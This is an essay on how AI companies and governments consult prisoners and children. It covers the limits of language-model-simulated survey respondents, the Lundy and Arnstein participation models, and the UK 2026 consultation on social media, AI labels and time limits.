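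The models also exaggerated how much people's identity determines their opinions. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulated answers. This could mislead an AI company. Suppose a prison has equal numbers of prisoners and officers, and 60 percent of prisoners and 40 percent of officers oppose a monitoring rule. Group membership then explains only 4 percent of the variation in opinion. If 95 percent of a model's simulated prisoners and 5 percent of its simulated officers oppose the rule, the figure rises to 81 percent, and the company will conclude that the groups are in conflict when their views mostly overlap.

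When language models simulate survey respondents, unusual people are the most likely to be missed. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) used real Americans' answers to 100 questions to measure how far each person was from the most similar simulated one. For the people with the poorest matches, that distance was 20 to 37 percent greater than the equivalent distance between real people, depending on the model and survey. In the main tests, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer separately from the real totals. Accuracy can also vary by ethnicity. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulation worked best for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less well for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

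### Better simulations start with an interview

The most promising improvement is to tell the model much more about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, and the model then predicted their answers to questions it had not seen them answer. The study has since been updated with Claude Opus 5.5.

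| Way of predicting a person's answers | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Model with a demographic description | 60.4 |
| Model with the person's interview | 69.4 |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

People contradict themselves about a fifth of the time, so 72.8 percent accuracy is impressive. Combining interviews and surveys also narrowed the accuracy gap between people with more and less education from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7. But with interviews alone, the gap between racial groups grew by 1.8 points.

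Nearly all the improvement came from interviewing the person. Predictions from a demographic description, which is all a company would have for someone it had never met, were about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The method could still help with hard-to-reach people, because one interview can inform predictions on many later questions. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so even half an hour with a prisoner might be useful. The prisoner would have to agree to let a model answer for him afterwards, and a simulation made from his interview would not represent other prisoners.

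### Why prisoners and children are hard cases

A language model simulating a prisoner would probably draw heavily on what outsiders have written about prisoners in news reports, court records and crime fiction. Outsiders can be badly wrong, as they were about prisoners' support for Democrats before The Marshall Project's 2020 survey.

Incite's 2024 survey offers a rare way to test such a simulation. In it, 54 percent of respondents approved of labour unions and 37 percent had no opinion, so a simulated sample in which everyone has a view would fail the test. About 56 percent first came into contact with the legal system before age 18, which a description by age, sex and race would leave out. But Incite has published these figures, so a newer model may have learned them in training. A model could also predict prisoners' views on unions well and still be wrong about their views on phone monitoring,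 on which there is no comparable survey.

For children, the best evidence comes from reading tests. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used the answers of 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who got 69 percent of the questions right. Models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes got 96 to 99 percent right. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than any model did. Balog and Bakken then limited how much of the text the model could retain, which made the model more realistic. They could measure the improvement only because they had real pupils' answers, and nobody has a similar collection of children's opinions on how AI should behave. Wang and colleagues' youngest participants were 18 because their human studies had an age requirement.

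Researchers nevertheless use simulated children in safety tests. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) has a model play a child aged 7 to 11 who writes short messages and sounds curious, confused or worried. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) defends the approach as a way to test chatbots without exposing real children to harmful exchanges. That is a good reason to use simulations, since dangerous advice to a nine-year-old is dangerous even if the simulated child is unrealistic. But developers can't learn what nine-year-olds want from the simulation, because an adult decided how the child should sound.

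### When the alternative is silence

Most AI companies have not visited a prison and may not do so soon. A letter from a prisoners' charity costs them almost nothing, and a panel of prisoners simulated by a language model costs little more. Either proxy might raise a concern that nobody on a commercial panel would think of, such as software mistaking slang for a threat. The company can check the concern against the software's records, so the proxy doesn't have to be typical or even very accurate. But no existing proxy is accurate enough to show how many prisoners share the concern.

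Neuman makes the more ambitious argument that a language model might approach a "view from everywhere" that no single person can reach, because it has no class, race or childhood of its own but was trained on text about many. He concedes that it has never experienced hunger or humiliation and that its training text has gaps. Wang and colleagues point to one of the largest gaps, the 37 percent of the world's people who had never used the internet.

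An easily obtained proxy could remove the pressure to ask people directly. Wang and colleagues give the example of autistic people, whose wish for accommodation and less stigma lost out to the medical treatment that relatives and carers wanted. A company that surveyed 500 simulated prisoners could easily come to believe that it had consulted real ones. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that its own survey simulator's answers "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions".

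When the people being simulated can speak for themselves, asking a small sample of them would expose the simulation's worst errors. If 90 percent of simulated prisoners support a rule but only 15 of 30 real prisoners do, the company should discard the simulation. It should also publish proxies' answers separately and leave proxies out of its count of participants. For infants, it could ask a parent, a paediatrician and a children's commissioner, and report where they disagree instead of averaging their answers.

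## Does what these groups say change any decision?

A company can question real children instead of simulated ones, record their answers accurately and still ignore what they said. In July 2026 the UK government published what young people wanted it to do about social media and AI, along with its decisions. Few consultations make it so easy to check what happened to each request.

### Two tests of participation

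Young people in a study by Laura Lundy, a professor of children's rights at Queen's University Belfast, complained that adults did not take their views seriously, according to Slaw's *Meaningful Participation of Children and Youth in Justice* (2026). Lundy (2007), in *'Voice' is not enough*, argued that phrases such as "pupil voice" capture only part of what Article 12 of the children's rights convention requires. Her model sets four conditions:

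- space: children have an opportunity to express a view;
- voice: adults help them to express it;
- audience: someone listens;
- influence: adults act on the view where appropriate.

The European Commission's *Lundy Model of Participation* (2022) points out that the conditions follow one another in time. Ireland's government has endorsed them in a national strategy. The phrase "where appropriate" gives adults a lot of discretion. *The Lundy Model*, a guide from an NHS body in north-west England, limits that discretion by asking that listeners have the power to act and that adults give a clear reason whenever they follow or reject a child's view.

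The American planner Sherry Arnstein devised a stricter test in 1969, after working on federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods. Her ladder of participation has eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people receive information, give opinions or sit on advisory boards, but officials can ignore them. People share in the decision or make it themselves only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

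The two tests can give different results. A company that seriously considers a teenager's proposal, rejects it and tells her why may have met all four of Lundy's conditions, but on Arnstein's ladder this counts only as consultation. Lundy's test is fairer for children, since few people think a ten-year-old should control a chatbot's rules. Arnstein's is useful for identifying organisations that describe consultation as partnership.

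OpenAI's 2025 survey was a consultation by Arnstein's test, because staff chose which changes to adopt. The English prison councils rank a little higher because managers must explain each refusal, but the governor still decides. Huang and colleagues gave the public more control than either, though only over the principles for a research model.

### Who answered the UK consultation

The consultation, "Growing Up in the Online World", ran from March 2 to May 26, 2026, and covered age limits for social media, addictive design and AI chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received 116,211 responses. Its *Summary of evidence document* (2026) shows that 33,141 were standard emails from a single campaign. About 14,000, or one in eight, came from young people aged 10 to 21, some of whom were adults. Of these young people, 9,017 belonged to a nationally representative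 panel and 5,113 had volunteered.

DSIT used its own AI tool, Consult, to analyse written answers to the main questionnaire. Consult suggested themes, officials corrected them, and Consult then counted how many people raised each one. Officials drew on themes from roughly the first 12,000 responses and checked later responses for anything new. On June 15, 20 days after the consultation closed, the government announced its main decision, a ban on social media for under-16s. An analysis this fast can be careful, but it leaves little time to change a policy in response to an unexpected request.

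The research company Savanta and two charities, UK Youth and Volunteering Matters, also held seven in-person "Hack" events, where young people debated and wrote proposals. Eight young people helped design the events and interpret the findings. Savanta's *Children's wellbeing online* (2026) lists 250 participants aged 10 to 18. Schools and youth organisations recruited many of them, so they were not a random sample.

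The participants raised AI without prompting, and at some events they discussed it more than social media. Savanta calls mandatory labels for AI-generated content their "single most consistent practical demand". The participants wanted an unmissable marker on any image, video or text that AI had created or edited. The events clearly gave them space and voice. The #iWill Movement (2026), the youth campaign that the two charities run, reports that the minister for AI and online safety attended the Belfast event, so the participants had some audience too.

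### What the government decided

The ban is due to take effect in spring 2027. In the representative survey, 76 percent of parents supported a minimum age of 16, but only 29 percent of young people supported a full ban. Another 48 percent of young people wanted under-16s to keep access to some platforms. But when parents had to rank the options, they put restrictions on particular features first, time limits second and a ban third (Shelley, 2026, *Should under-16s be banned from social media?*).

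The government presented the result differently on its web page. It announced that two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed to use "at least some" platforms, as govdiff's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) records. This figure seems to combine supporters of a full ban with the larger group who wanted younger teenagers to keep some access. In the survey of volunteers, 34 percent of young people opposed age restrictions, and the remaining two-thirds included the 47 percent who wanted access to some platforms. The statement is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for support for the full ban.

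The full response, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), is more candid. It gives the 34 and 47 percent figures and admits that many young people did not favour the ban, but argues that the existing system was failing them and needed a reset. It also says that young people "directly shaped" the measures. That is plausible for the rules on addictive design, which many of them had criticised, but parents and the communications regulator, Ofcom, had similar concerns. The response does not show which measures the government would have dropped without young people's support.

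The table compares the decisions with the six requests from the events, as listed in UK Youth's *Beyond the ban* (2026).

| Request | Decision by July 2026 | Reason in the July response |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted versions of social media for younger users | Not adopted; under-16s lose access | Explains the ban, but not why it is better than restricted versions |
| Compulsory breaks, limits on scrolling, no autoplay | Partly adopted, mostly through default settings at 16 and 17 | Yes |
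| Age checks that work | Adopted; Ofcom to assess methods | Yes |
| Legally required labels on AI-generated content | None | None |
| Transparent algorithms that users can control | Personalised feeds off by default at 16 and 17; no new duty to explain algorithms | Only for the default setting |
| Media literacy in secondary schools | Adopted | Yes |

Time limits are the clearest case of agreement. In the representative survey, 84 percent of young people supported at least one kind. Social media companies will have to block access for 16- and 17-year-olds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless the user changes the setting. The government had piloted a 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. curfew with about 300 teenagers, but changed the hours because older teenagers go to bed later. It considered a compulsory curfew but wanted to give 16- and 17-year-olds a choice. It also cited an Ofcom experiment on a mock platform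 in which 95 percent of participants kept the protective settings on.

Some participants wanted companies to remove public "like" counts, which they thought encouraged people to compare themselves with others. DSIT decided not to restrict likes for now. It reasoned that the overnight limit and the changes to feeds would already give teenagers more control, and promised to reconsider if necessary. A participant may find this unconvincing, since an overnight limit doesn't prevent comparisons during the day, but she knows what the government decided and can dispute its reason.

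### The missing answer on labels

In November, Illingworth (2026), in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*, accused the government of leaving the request for labels unanswered. He is right about the July response, which contains no measure on labels, no refusal to introduce them and no explanation. The closest it comes is a promise to teach children about deepfakes and mentions of learning to spot AI-generated content. Those lessons may be useful, but they would leave children to detect content that the participants wanted companies to label. Illingworth also searched an October House of Lords debate on AI and children and found that none of its 23 speakers mentioned labels.

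Some of his other points need correcting. His title suggests that 14,000 children gave the same answer, but the demand came from the 250 participants at the events, and Savanta's summary gives no survey figure for it. He dates the government's response to August 7, but the government published it on July 15 and added a web version on August 7. He emphasises that pupils will not start the new curriculum until September 2028, but new guidance on relationships and health education, which covers deepfakes and chatbots, applied from September 2026.

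The government may have had a reason for saying nothing about labels. They would affect everyone who uses the internet, while this consultation was mainly about children's access to it. Officials had already asked about labelling in a separate consultation on copyright and AI, which opened in December 2024, so they may have planned to deal with it elsewhere. But the government could have explained this in one sentence of its July response, which runs to about 40 pages and includes the views of companies that sell private internet connections.

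There are also reasonable arguments against the request. *Human or AI*, from The Dais, reports a survey experiment using a mock version of Facebook, in which small labels had no meaningful effect on Canadians' trust in a post or willingness to share it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warns that a generic "AI-generated" label often gives people too little information, and that editing software can remove the hidden data that labels rely on. The Canadian result applies to small labels, though, whereas the young people had asked for one that nobody could miss.

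### Hearing, answering and following

An organisation hears a request when someone with the power to act on it understands it. It answers the request when it tells the people who asked what it decided and why. It follows the request when it does what they wanted. The government heard the demand for labels well enough to publish it, but did not answer it. It answered the objection to public like counts but did not follow it. It at least partly followed the demand for time limits.

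Naylor, who heads Volunteering Matters, argues that the consultation did not fail just because young people and the government disagreed. Ministers have to weigh other evidence and other people's interests, and young people have a right to have their views seriously considered but not necessarily adopted. She has some interest in saying this because DSIT hired her charity to help run the events, but the principle is sound. If organisers had to adopt every popular request, they would probably ask only about things they were already willing to change.

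An AI company can also have good reasons to refuse a group's request. The request may be illegal, technically impossible or dangerous to people who weren't consulted, or it may contradict what another group asked for. For example, OpenAI rejected its survey participants' wish for narrowly targeted political content because of the risk of manipulation. A small group may also be unrepresentative. Responses from 250 young people can show that labels on edited photographs deserve consideration, but not that most teenagers want every edited photograph labelled.

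Silence should be harder for a company to justify than for a government. Voters can remove a government, and opposition politicians can question its ministers, although children depend on adults for both. Nobody outside a company can make it explain a rule in a chatbot's constitution, unless the law requires an explanation. But a company can often act faster. Savanta found that chatbots that behave like romantic partners or close friends were among young people's biggest worries about AI, and a developer could change how its model behaves without waiting for Parliament.

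### Two public appeals

On September 22, 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told a meeting in New York that children are the first generation to grow up with AI, "yet often the last to be asked for their views". Global Issues' *‘Ask us first’* (2026) reports that his office and its partners had surveyed more than 1,000 children in 49 countries. The children worried about fake images of real people, companies exploiting their data, and AI replacing relationships with friends, teachers or therapists. They wanted adults to listen to them before making decisions. The survey averaged only about 20 children per country, so it is better for identifying worries than for comparing countries.

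Türk had a powerful audience in New York, where the presidents of France and Kenya and the prime ministers of Spain and Australia chaired the meeting. The closest thing to an official response is a coalition that was launched in Geneva in July, before his speech. Seventeen countries have joined it, and it aims to involve children when organisations design, deploy and monitor AI systems. But a government can join such a coalition without responding to what any particular child has said.

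A month later, a youth-led AI safety group in the United States published its own demands. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists the group's four main goals: preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own AI laws, protecting people from digital fakes, and designing AI to help and protect people. Adults don't usually ask young people about the first two, and a consultation limited to screen time and homework will miss some of what teenagers think.

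The group would also find it hard to measure its influence. If Congress leaves state laws in place, as the group wanted, it may be because governors or state legislators demanded it. An official who replied in writing could say whether the group's arguments made any difference, and which of the four goals the government rejected.

### What an adequate answer contains

An organiser should first publish a list of requests, ideally before it decides on any of them, so that it cannot quietly drop the awkward ones. Participants need a chance to correct the list, as the Irish children's assembly could correct the adults' draft. For a vote with more than a thousand statements, the organiser would need to merge some of them. The UK events produced six main requests, which an organiser could answer in a page.

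Each request then needs a decision. "We will consider this" counts as one only if it comes with a date. The reason should be specific enough for someone to challenge it. Suppose a company that makes a chatbot and an image generator received the young people's request for labels. It might reply:

- **Request:** Put a visible marker on every image, video or text that AI has created or edited.
- **Decision:** Yes for images and video, from next March. No for text.
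- **Reason:** A pupil who uses AI only to correct her spelling would have to label her whole essay, and anyone can remove a marker from text by retyping it.
- **What would change our minds:** A marker that survives copying and can distinguish writing from correction.

A 15-year-old could object that the label might simply say "edited with AI", and the company would then have to defend its decision or change it. If the company had written only that it takes transparency seriously, she would have no specific decision to object to.

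DSIT's handling of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can help children get round age checks, comes close to this standard. The government decided not to ban VPNs or set an age limit for them, citing risks to privacy and the danger that children would move to less safe services. It promised an update within a year of the social media ban taking effect, and said it could act if there was evidence of widespread evasion.

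Finally, the organiser has to return the results to participants in a form they can use. DSIT published a version of its response for young people. The Australian prison jurors also wanted researchers to report back to them, and someone who cannot read would need a recording or a visit. Courts offer a good model for explaining refusals. Slaw describes judges who write their decisions as letters to the child, setting out the child's views and what the judge did about them. In an English case in 2017, Mr Justice Peter Jackson wrote to a 14-year-old boy, whom he called Sam, to explain why he would not let him move to Scandinavia with his father.

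A promise to keep listening is only useful if somebody remains responsible for it. In July DSIT committed to "ongoing structured involvement" of young people while officials write the detailed rules. Shelley reported that by late August the government had divided DSIT's work among three other departments. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the DSIT paper that opened the consultation, is now marked on the official website as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. AI companies also reorganise their teams and rewrite their rulebooks, so a reply to these groups should name who will deal with deferred requests and by when.

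### Is it worse to be ignored than never asked?

Arnstein thought participation without power was empty and frustrating, and that it let officials claim to have considered everyone while only some people benefited. If nobody had asked young people about social media, for example, the government could not have made its "two-thirds" statement, which made the ban seem more popular among them than it was. An AI company could similarly publicize a prison workshop after rejecting everything the prisoners proposed.

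Many participants nevertheless seem to value taking part. The #iWill Movement's *Growing up in the online world consultation* quotes five of the eight young people who helped to run the UK events. They enjoyed hearing other people's views and helping participants to express theirs. This is weak evidence, because the organisers chose and published the quotations, and these five had far more responsibility than someone who attended for a day. The five also wanted more than enjoyment, and one said she was determined to fight for legislation that directly reflects young people's views.

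Experiments give some support to both sides. In a 1990 study by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, some students could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who commented afterwards could not influence the target, but they still thought the procedure was fairer than those who could not comment did, though less fair than those who commented beforehand did. Earlier experiments by Robert Folger and colleagues suggest that the benefit of having a say can disappear when people learn that others also consider the outcome unfair. The UK participants may be in a similar position over labels, because they can learn from Savanta's report that young people at other events wanted the same thing.

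A consultation that cannot change anything may well be worse than none for a teenager who has described being bullied or a prisoner who has criticised the software that monitors him. Both have taken a bigger risk than a student who gives up an hour in a laboratory and loses little if nobody listens. Organisers can reduce the danger by explaining, when they invite people, which decisions are still open, who will make them and when participants will get an answer. If the company has already decided what to do about the monitoring software, it should tell the prisoner before he chooses whether to speak.
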